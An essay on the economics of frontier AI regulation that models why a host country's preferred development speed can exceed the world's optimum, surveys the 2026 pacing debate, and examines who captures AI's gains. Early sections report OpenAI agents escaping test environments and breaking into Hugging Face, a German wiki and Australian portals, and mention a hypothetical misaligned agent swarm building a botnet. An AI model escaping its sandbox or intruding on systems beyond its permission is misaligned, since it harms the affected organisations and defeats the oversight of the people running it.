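# Nationally captured gains and globally shared risks in frontier AI regulation

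## Frontier AI, the countries that host it, and risks that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. As of late 2026, companies in the United States and China build nearly all of it, and those two governments have by far the most direct legal authority over how the developers train, test and secure their systems. People in other countries also use these systems, and they too would suffer if one caused a catastrophe that crossed borders. A legislature that regulates frontier AI answers to its own voters, but part of the risk falls on people who can't vote there.

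Frontier AI has already caused small-scale harm across borders. During the summer of 2026, several of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environments. As Parrack (2026) recounted in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. In Australia, they got into a non-public portal for Medicare statistics and a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Neither Germany nor Australia hosts OpenAI. Their governments can investigate break-ins afterwards and set conditions on what companies sell to their citizens, but sales conditions do little to prevent damage that a system causes in testing, before anyone sells it.

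### Who builds frontier AI, and where

The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has more competing developers, but its leading developer is weaker. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) described a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, which it attributed to chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

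Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research organisation Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries combined. Parrack puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, somewhat higher than those shares imply. A year earlier, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, gave 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. These estimates rely on different sources, so China's share may not actually have fallen, but all of them put the United States ahead of China.

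The location of AI chips is only a rough guide to which country can regulate the developers. Here, a host country is the state whose territory and law the developers mainly fall under. The word "mainly" allows for cases such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. Ownership of compute also points to the United States. Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

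Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without a frontier developer must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government gains leverage over it, for example by restricting service or withholding the best models. If it holds back, it risks falling behind economically and militarily. They were arguing for a joint project among mid-sized economies, which gave them a reason to present the choice starkly, and they concede that freely downloadable models may be adequate for many commercial uses. But neither choice gives the country control over how carefully an American or Chinese laboratory tests its next model.

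### Externalities, public goods and sizes of catastrophe

An externality is a cost or benefit, such as factory smoke, that falls on people other than those who made the decision behind it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how highly capable, general-purpose AI could produce global externalities, because malicious actors anywhere could use a model's skill in chemistry, synthetic biology or hacking, and accidents could become more serious as people put AI in charge of higher-stakes work.

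Externalities can also be positive. A drug that an American model helps to discover may cure patients in Peru. A government that considers only its own citizens therefore ignores some foreign gains as well as some foreign losses. Whether its policy is too reckless or too cautious for the world depends on which of these is larger, so a claim that it will be too reckless needs an argument.

Safety from an AI catastrophe has the features of a global public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, test whether a good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it. Ocean fish stocks fail the first test because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest, and satellite networks fail the second because the operator can lock people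 out. A stable climate passes both tests, as does a low chance of AI disaster. If American laboratories train their models more carefully, Australians become safer too, without making Americans any less safe, and no one could stop them from benefiting.

Public goods like AI safety tend to be undersupplied, because whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit and everyone else can free-ride. Blomquist and colleagues apply this point to both companies and nations. They also note an exception that economists call a privileged group, in which one actor is so large that its own share of the benefit covers the whole cost, so it provides the good whether or not others contribute. The United States might be in that position on AI safety. If so, it would do a good deal of safety work purely out of self-interest, but still less than would be best for the world, because it would stop once further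 spending no longer paid off at home.

People in this debate use "catastrophe" for very different things. One possible cause is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Another is deliberate misuse by humans. Two other terms describe the size of the damage, whatever its cause. Extinction-level harm kills everyone or nearly everyone, in every country. A sub-extinction catastrophe causes very large losses, but most of humanity survives.

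The Hugging Face incident met half of the definition of loss of control. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, but no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) suggested that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be toward the mild end of sub-extinction catastrophes. Whether a catastrophe would cause extinction matters a great deal for national incentives, because extinction would kill the host country's own citizens along with everyone else, whereas the losses from a smaller disaster could fall mostly abroad.

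### Three gaps between interests

Arguments about AI regulation often run together three conflicts of interest.

One conflict of interest is between a firm and its own country. The firm pays for safety work and keeps the revenue from a faster release, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, many of them in the same country. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this mathematically in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a disaster costs two competing AI firms only their future profits. They remark that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also bore some of society's losses. The usual remedies are liability law, inspections and licensing, which a government can apply to its own companies without other countries' agreement.

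Even if a host government made every laboratory on its soil behave exactly as the national interest required, that interest would still differ from the world's. Deaths in Lagos or Jakarta would count only to the extent that the host's citizens cared about them, or lost trade and allies because of them. In practice, governments do give foreigners some weight, but much less than their own people. The difference would exist even without competition between countries, because a country that hosted every frontier developer would still set its rules by its own gains and losses.

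The American and Chinese governments might also both prefer that both countries slow AI development, yet each might continue for fear that the other would take the lead.

When gains are captured nationally and risks are shared globally, a country's interests differ from the world's, and rivalry widens that gap. A country benefits from getting ahead of a rival, but much of that benefit is the rival's loss, so the world as a whole gains little or nothing. The country takes on extra risk for the sake of the lead, and everyone shares that risk.

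Even a careful writer can easily lose sight of the difference between harm to one country and harm to the world. Parrack reasonably asked whether slowing down is compatible with US national security, and wrote that safety failures could now "harm the American public or cause other externalities". The incidents he then listed included the German wiki and the Australian portal. Cassandra Steer, a reader, commented that the text referred to harm to the American public but then gave international examples.

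### From a warning in 2023 to the pacing debate of 2026

In a brief, early statement of the problem in 2023, Ho and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities argued that national regulation may fail even inside the country that adopts it, because AI products and AI accidents both cross borders. They added that the geopolitical benefits of AI "may disincline states to adequately regulate" it. People were already using national competitiveness as an argument against regulation, and Ho and colleagues expected that such pressure might grow as AI advanced. They concluded that states may eventually need agreements with some monitoring of compliance, but acknowledged that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult.

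In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies made much the same complaint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank IFP later put the number of signatories above 1,300. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked Washington to back work with other countries on the technical and policy tools that pacing would require. Christian Ryan of Anthropic signed "as a foreign national" and called a US-backed effort existential.

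Pacing means deliberately slowing or pausing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Supporters differ on how far to go. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) understand it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Parrack means a cap on research and development that lets companies keep deploying their existing models. Amodei's version, published in September, explicitly rules out a halt to training.

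Amodei gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents would do. The essay set out three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
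3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could follow a coordinated plan without losing its commercial advantage or its lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

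The main objection to slowing down was that a rival would press ahead. Leavy (2026) put it bluntly in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard found that the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, which Amodei also makes, was asserted more than demonstrated. Bauschard asked which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

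Supporters of pacing mostly replied that the United States could slow down without losing its lead over China. Parrack argues that the American lead in research is only a few months, while the lead in compute is worth years. A leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore match China's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and deployment. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress at the frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal.

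The strength of that last point depends on where Chinese capability comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. American pacing holds back both countries if the derived part is large, but lets China close the gap if it is small. The size of today's gap does not show which is true, and the case for pacing without China depends heavily on the answer. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, preferred to test whether China would slow down too, and urged both governments to raise loss of control and pacing in their September dialogue.

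Other critics questioned who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. Karpf's complaint concerned the gap between firms and the public, and Amodei moved some way toward it in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include outside testing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and noted that a White House accord had by then advocated steps similar to Anthropic's arrangement with its evaluators. He still rejected a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because, Amodei argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

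Legislation of that kind would leave the decision with the host country. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wanted a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity to make the decision instead of laboratories or national governments.

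## Why a country's best policy can differ from the world's

A competent, well-informed government can choose a pace of AI development that is too fast for the world without misjudging its own country's interests. The argument has three premises:

1. The government chooses the policy that is best for its own country.
2. Faster development brings larger gains but also a larger expected loss from catastrophe, and beyond some speed each further increase costs the world more than it brings.
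3. The country receives a larger share of the world's gains than of the world's losses.

If all three are true, the best policy for the host country is faster and riskier than the best policy for the world. At the speed that is best for the world, a small increase in speed would add as much harm as gain. A host country that keeps half of the extra gain and suffers a tenth of the extra harm would benefit overall, so its government would go faster.

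Global danger alone doesn't make a country's best policy differ from the world's. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes AI development as a risk to all of humanity, not only to the states that carry it out. That may well be right, but if the gains spread as widely as the danger, the host country would want AI to develop at the speed that is best for the world.

### A model of one government's choice

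Let x be the speed of AI development that a government permits, from 0 for a complete halt to 1 for as fast as developers can go. Fudenberg and Koh measure the speed of firms on the same scale. A government could regulate many other things, but speed may matter most. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing through a period of very rapid progress. In the model, making every laboratory spend a quarter of its compute on safety cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, whereas a common limit on research cut it to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario as an illustration, so the comparison between the two policies is more informative than the exact figures.

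World gains are G(2x − x²). They grow with speed, but by less with each increase, and reach G at full speed. Expected world harm is Hx², which grows slowly at first and then faster, reaching H at full speed. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so H = 100 could represent a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000.

The world's net gain is therefore

W(x) = G(2x − x²) − Hx².

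It is highest where the extra gain from a little more speed, 2G(1 − x), equals the extra harm, 2Hx. Solving for x gives the global optimum:

x = G/(G + H).

A country with benefit share b and harm share d has a net gain of bG(2x − x²) − dHx². Its own extra gain equals its own extra harm when 2bG(1 − x) = 2dHx, which gives the national optimum:

x = bG/(bG + dH).

If G and H are both 100, the world does best at a speed of 0.5, but a host that gets half of the gains and suffers a tenth of the harm prefers 50/(50 + 10), or about 0.83. These shares are only illustrative. The share of the gains a host keeps is an empirical question, and its share of the harm depends on the kind of catastrophe.

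| Speed | World gains | Expected world harm | Host's net gain | Everyone else's net gain | World's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 30.6 | 2.8 | 15.0 | 12.8 | 27.8 |
| 0.50 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.83 | 97.2 | 69.4 | 41.7 | −13.9 | 27.8 |

By developing frontier AI at its preferred speed of 0.83 instead of 0.5, the host gains 6.7 and the rest of the world loses a total of 28.9. The rest of the world would be better off with no frontier AI development than with development at 0.83.

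Much of that damage comes from speed that benefits the host very little. If the host slowed from 0.83 to 0.70, it would lose only about 1.1, and the world as a whole would gain about 14. The exact numbers depend on the formulas, but the general pattern does not. A country loses almost nothing by moving a little way from its own optimum, so the host would lose little from the first steps towards the global optimum and more from later ones.

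### The ratio of benefit share to harm share

Dividing the top and bottom of the national formula by d shows that b and d matter only through their ratio, b/d. The host above has a ratio of 5, so a much smaller country with 5% of the gains and 1% of the harm would choose the same speed. Even with different curves, a ratio of 5 means that the host keeps speeding up until one more unit of gain for the world comes with five more units of harm.

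When a country's share of the gains (b) equals its share of the harm (d), there is no distortion, even if the country is small and most of the harm falls abroad. A country with 1% of the gains and 1% of the harm prefers 0.5, just as the world does, because its gains and harm are both scaled down by the same factor.

A country that gets little of the benefit and much of the harm wants more caution than the global optimum. With 2% of the gains and 10% of the harm, the ratio of its gain share to its harm share is one fifth, and its preferred speed is about 0.17. If that country set the pace for everyone, the world's net gain would be 27.8, the same as under the reckless host. The two net gains are equal because the model sets G equal to H. The country would have some reason to object even to the global optimum, where its own gains would be 1.5 and its expected harm 2.5. The best policy for the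 world as a whole may leave some countries worse off unless others compensate them.

So moving the decision from the host to the countries that face most of the danger wouldn't be enough. In the example, a bloc of all the countries other than the host would choose about 0.36. An assembly representing all of humanity, like the one Landemore proposed, would be better placed to find the global optimum, because its members would together receive all of the gains and suffer all of the harm.

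The same ratio appears in Gan's model of N competing laboratories. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Gan points out that this has the same effect as multiplying every private gain from speed by N.

### What economists say about shared costs and large members

Economists worked out most of this logic long before AI. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou distinguished what an investment yields to the investor from what it yields to society. The two differ when the investment has externalities, good or bad. Pigou concluded that government intervention could then raise a nation's total income. This remedy is mostly unavailable between countries, because no government has the authority to tax or fine the United States or China.

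Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, questioned whether making the polluter pay was the right response. If bargaining cost nothing, the people living near a smoky factory could pay it to stop whenever the smoke harmed them more than stopping would cost the owner. In the example, other countries could offer the host any sum between 6.7 and 28.9 to slow down to 0.5, and both sides would be better off. But each country would prefer the others to pay, and they would all need to know that the host had slowed down.

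The theory of public goods describes the same problem by treating safety as a public good. Samuelson formalized the theory in 1954 and showed that a group should provide a public good until the combined benefit to all its members of one more unit equals the cost of that unit. *Private Good, Externality, Public Good* connects Samuelson's theory to Pigou's by showing that a public good is a special case of an externality.

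In the simplest public-good models, whoever provides the good bears its whole cost. For AI, this would mean that the host bore the entire cost of going slower (b = 1). With a harm share of a tenth, it would then choose a speed of about 0.91. In reality, foreigners bear part of that cost. The host ignores their part, which partly offsets its neglect of foreign harm.

Mancur Olson argued that a group's largest member tends to provide most of a public good. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied this to countries in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which can buy defence at the same price. Big Atlantis values defence more, so on its own it would buy more. Once they are allies, each benefits from what the other buys, so each has less reason to buy its own. Big Atlantis ends up buying as much as it would have alone. That is already more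 than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys none. The total is still too low for the alliance, because Big Atlantis ignores what further defence would be worth to its ally.

Real allies don't share the burden quite so unevenly. Countries that receive free defence are in effect richer and may spend some of the gain on more defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg, the smallest NATO member in the comparison, spent 1.7%. But Portugal, the second smallest, was fighting colonial wars in Africa and spent 7.7%, more than any other member except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser also made an exception for all-out war, when countries may want as much defence as they can get. Britain didn't reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew.

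The closest parallel to pacing involves restraint rather than spending. Zeckhauser later observed that when OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, cut production to keep prices high, Saudi Arabia, its biggest producer, had to cut its own output disproportionately.

The suggestion that the United States might be a privileged group on AI safety is based on Olson's argument. In the example, a host whose share of the harm was 0.3 instead of 0.1 would slow from 0.83 to about 0.63. But a country's stake in defence doesn't affect what it pays for a tank, whereas a country with a large AI industry gives up more for each bit of restraint. A host with a large stake in safety usually also has a large stake in speed, and which matters more depends on the ratio of the two.

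Acid rain is evidence from outside AI that governments undervalue harm to their neighbours. Some of the sulphur from a country's power stations falls on other countries. *Optimal Acid Rain Abatement Policy for Europe* (Halkos and Hutton, 1994) found that the sulphur did more environmental damage than it would have if European countries had cooperated. Because acid rain damages forests and lakes year after year, governments could measure the damage and adjust their policies, a chance they may not get with an AI catastrophe.

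### How well the premises hold

The formulas treat a government as a single agent that sets the speed of development. In practice, ministries, legislators and regulators want different things, and companies make many of the decisions. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so the companies still choose how fast to go. A company's ratio of benefit to harm may be far higher than its country's. If it collected 5% of the world's gains and suffered 0.1% of the harm, its ratio would be 50 and its preferred speed about 0.98.

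Lobbying can shift policy towards what AI companies want. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote their national interests, while companies sometimes try to capture those rules. But a captured regulator won't necessarily favour speed. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A company that is ahead might welcome rules that slow its challengers.

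The effect of political leaders' short horizons is less clear. Pigou described tenant farmers who, near the end of a lease, took so much out of the land that its yield fell for years afterwards. A president might similarly enjoy an AI boom and leave the danger to a successor. If such a leader counted all of the host's gains but only half of its expected harm, the ratio would double to 10 and the preferred speed would rise from 0.83 to 0.91. But the danger could also come first. In the scenario behind Gan's figures, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field within 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three months. A catastrophe could then easily happen within one term of office, before many of the medical and economic benefits arrived.

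Even modest concern for foreigners would make a large difference. Suppose the host's voters care about a gain or loss abroad a tenth as much as about one at home. The share of the benefits that their government counts rises only from 0.5 to 0.55, because the country already receives half of them. The share of the harm it counts nearly doubles, from 0.1 to 0.19, because 90% of the harm falls abroad. Its preferred speed drops to about 0.74, which avoids nearly half of the loss that the host's haste would have caused the world. This calculation doesn't show that voters care that much, only that a country could behave much better towards foreigners without valuing them equally.

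Safety rules can also bring gains, which the model leaves out because it assumes that benefits are always highest at full speed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that the benefits societies get from new technology depend largely on the quality of regulation. Businesses may be slow to adopt AI systems they can't trust, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes systems more capable. Suppose that world gains peak at a speed of 0.8 and fall beyond it, following 100(1.6x − x²)/0.64. The host's preferred speed drops from 0.83 to 0.71, while the world's barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.49. About a third of the gap disappears even if the host gives no weight to foreigners, but the host still goes faster than is best for the world.

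The assumption that slower is safer can also fail. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates month by month. If all of the danger came from use and accumulated at a constant rate regardless of capability, a slower pace would only prolong the exposure, and the host's haste would make everyone safer. In Gan's baseline case, slowing down reduces risk because researchers have more time to learn how to make each new model safe.

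One government's policy does not determine the risk to the world if a rival keeps developing AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a leading country and a follower six months behind it that races throughout. A monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country made that country less likely to cause a catastrophe, but raised the probability of one somewhere in the world. The ceiling slowed the leader late, when the follower could catch up at a high level of capability. A rule that spread the delay more evenly avoided this problem. A government that wants to protect the world therefore has to consider how its rules will affect its rival, as well as how fast its own companies go.

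Rivalry also gives countries and companies a reason to hurry regardless of who suffers the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows that when two economies each value being more capable than the other, both put less effort into alignment than would be best for the world. In Gan's model of laboratories, when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, and the laboratories' neglect of the danger they pose to one another accounts for the rest. When the probability is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. The model leaves out losses to everyone other than the laboratories, so these percentages don't carry over to countries, whose neglect of harm to outsiders could matter much more.

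## How much of the economic gain the host country keeps

The worked example used an illustrative figure of half for the host country's share of the world's gains from frontier AI. The United States, home of the three strongest developers, might get more than half or much less. A company that sells a useful service normally keeps only part of the value it creates. Its customers get the rest, and many of them live abroad.

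The gain from an AI service is what it is worth to its users minus the cost of the resources that go into it. Sellers, meaning the developers and everyone who supplies them, take part of the gain as profit or unusually high pay. The rest is users' surplus: what the service is worth to users beyond its price. Suppose sellers keep a fraction s of the gain, and the host country receives a fraction p of the sellers' part and a fraction u of the users' part. Its benefit share is then

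b = sp + (1 − s)u.

A host country that receives 80% of the gain going to sellers and 25% of the gain going to users gets about 31% of the total if sellers keep 10% of it, and about 64% if they keep 70%. Owning the leading companies therefore makes a country the main winner only if those companies can keep much of the value they create.

### Where the sellers' money goes

If a German firm would pay up to a dollar for some work by Anthropic's model Claude but pays 20 cents, the other 80 cents of value stays in Germany. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure and had operating income of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion, or about 8%. At those proportions, nearly 10 of the 20 cents would pay for compute and infrastructure, less than 2 would be operating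 profit, and about 9 would cover staff, sales and everything else.

Developers' profits are thus the smallest of these streams, and until recently they were negative. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's audited accounts, put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. More than half of the costs were for research and development, so OpenAI was mostly paying for future models rather than losing money on each sale. Investors expect profits later. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was aiming for a $1 trillion valuation.

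A developer's loss is not necessarily its country's loss. OpenAI paid $17.2 billion to Microsoft in 2025, about half of all its costs, and that money went from one American company to another. Anthropic spends in a similar way. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, lists the partners to which the company had by then committed at least $518 billion over the next decade:

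- about $161 billion for equipment leases related to Broadcom
- at least $111 billion to Google
- $110 billion to Amazon
- up to $84.5 billion to Elon Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic can cancel
- $31 billion to Microsoft
- more than $20 billion to the chip designer AMD

All six are American, but they buy much of their hardware abroad. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea supply memory, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. These suppliers have few competitors, so they can raise prices when chips are scarce, and some of the gain then goes to their own countries. The American think tank CNAS notes in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) that semiconductor companies have already earned substantial revenue from the AI boom, while the companies that build models still face basic questions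 about how to make a profit.

Shareholders have a claim on whatever profits the developers eventually make. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon and Google held stakes worth over $300 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, and Amazon could raise its stake to almost 24% by converting the rest of its notes. The seven founders own another 12.6%, according to *Anthropic IPO* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The two American companies and the founders together hold about 41% of Anthropic.

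Foreigners also own part of Anthropic. Its backers include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2026). Its May funding announcement also named Baillie Gifford of Edinburgh, Brookfield of Canada, Samsung and SK hynix (Anthropic, 2026). That round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so foreigners would have received less than 7% of the company even if they had supplied all the money. Their total stake is larger than the list of direct investors suggests, because foreign savers and pension funds also own part of the company indirectly, through shares in Amazon and Google.

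Foreign ownership can also move gains out of the country where the research happens. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Britain still gets the salaries and the income tax on them, but the profits belong to the shareholders of an American company.

The host country currently gains more through pay than through profit. Anthropic's stock-based pay in the first half of 2026 was $2.2 billion for about 5,300 staff, or roughly $415,000 each on top of salaries. Only the part above what these people could have earned elsewhere is a gain from AI, but for many of them that part must be large.

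So far, the host government has collected tax mostly from AI companies' employees, because a company with losses owes little corporate tax. A profitable multinational can assign its software rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and book its profits there. This costs the host government more than it costs the country as a whole, because the same shareholders own the profits wherever the company books them. The customer's country may collect sales tax but usually gets little of the profit.

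About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's prospectus. That third is American income from foreign use. The other two thirds moved between Americans, making some richer without adding to the country's gain. American cloud companies also take a share of sales abroad. Sales through their marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

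### How much users keep

History suggests that users end up with nearly all of the value of an innovation. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations since the Second World War. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving as extra profit until imitators force prices down. Nordhaus measured how much of the productivity growth across the economy, excluding farming, had shown up in profits rather than in lower prices.

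That figure combines two estimates. Innovators initially kept about 7% of the gain from an innovation, and their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year. The gain to society doesn't shrink in the same way, because people go on using the better method after the inventor's advantage has gone. In a simplified version of the calculation, with an initial share a, a yearly decay rate λ and a discount rate r, the innovator's share of all present and future gains is

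s = a × r/(r + λ).

A discount rate of 9% gives 7% × 9/29, or about 2.2%. A government that cares mainly about the next few years should use a number closer to 7%.

Nordhaus also used the estimate to examine the boom in technology stocks in the late 1990s. If the "new economy" made up 5% of output and its productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year, it would at first add about $75 billion a year to social surplus. If the companies could keep 90% of that surplus, their value should rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. So the stock prices made sense only if companies could keep about forty times the share of surplus that innovators had kept in the past. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. That increase is evidence of what investors expect Anthropic to earn, but investors' expectations for technology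 companies in the late 1990s were badly wrong.

Nordhaus's average covers innovations as different as better machine tools and new ways of running a shop, and frontier AI may not be typical of them. Competitors might copy it faster. If this halved the profits from each model every year, the innovator's share would fall to about 1%. But a company that keeps replacing its own models can stay ahead even though each one soon becomes outdated. If its initial share were 30% and its profits shrank by only 5% a year, it would keep about 19%. Both calculations are only illustrations, but users would get about four fifths of the gain even in the case that favours developers.

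The main reason to doubt that the host country keeps most of the gain is that much of it goes to users, including those abroad. But the host's own citizens and businesses are users too. In Nordhaus's data, most of the consumers who benefited from American innovations were presumably American. The host's share of AI's benefits depends largely on who uses AI and how much they benefit from it.

The United States' share of the gains from AI looks much smaller when measured by users than by revenue. According to 杨's report, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. The United States has about 340 million people, so even if all of them used ChatGPT every week, more than 60% of its users would live elsewhere. But two thirds of Anthropic's revenue came from the United States. Revenue is probably the better guide to where the large economic gains are now, because a company that pays to automate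 its programming gets more from AI than a person who asks a free chatbot for a recipe. However, revenue understates the gains to users who benefit a lot but can't pay much, such as a student in Lagos with no other tutor.

Countries also differ in how well they can use the AI they buy. An IMF working paper by Cerutti and colleagues, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), modelled differences in industry mix, readiness to adopt AI, and access to data and technology. It estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Most advanced economies don't host frontier developers, but countries such as Germany or Japan could still gain a great deal by using AI developed elsewhere.

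British policy leans towards promoting AI adoption. Ritchie and colleagues describe a government that chose to regulate AI where people use it and had not yet regulated frontier development when they wrote. They say regulators' tasks include removing barriers to adoption and using AI safely in public services. For a country with little control over the main developers, getting hospitals and small firms to use AI well may be worth more than any share of the developers' profits.

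### What could raise the host's share

More capable AI could shift value from users to sellers, and from foreigners to Americans. Computing power is already scarce, and Anthropic predicted in its prospectus that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". When compute is scarce, customers bid the price up towards what the service is worth to them, and their surplus shrinks. Much of the extra revenue would go to the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

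The industry's cost structure may also leave only a few sellers. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, while serving one more user is cheap. Abecassis and colleagues argue that this produces winner-take-most markets, and they project that the hardware cost of a leading training run will grow from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Fewer companies can afford each new generation of models. But even if all the surviving companies were American, foreign customers would benefit as long as those companies competed on price. The host country could take much more from foreign customers only if its developers both beat their foreign rivals and stopped undercutting one another.

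Automated research could make a lead last longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If a slightly better model speeds up development of the next, competitors may never catch up, and the 20% yearly decay in Nordhaus's estimate would be far too high.

A developer with a very capable system might also keep it for its own use instead of selling it. CNAS counts such use among the four main markets for AI. Today, a foreign drug company that uses Claude to find a medicine owns the patent. If the developer ran the search itself, it would own the patent and collect the surplus that now goes to the drug company, though patients would still benefit.

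The last possibility is that the host government controls who may use the best models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the withdrawal and adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The reason was security. A week into the withdrawal, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said the government feared people would get round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model and use it for hacking.

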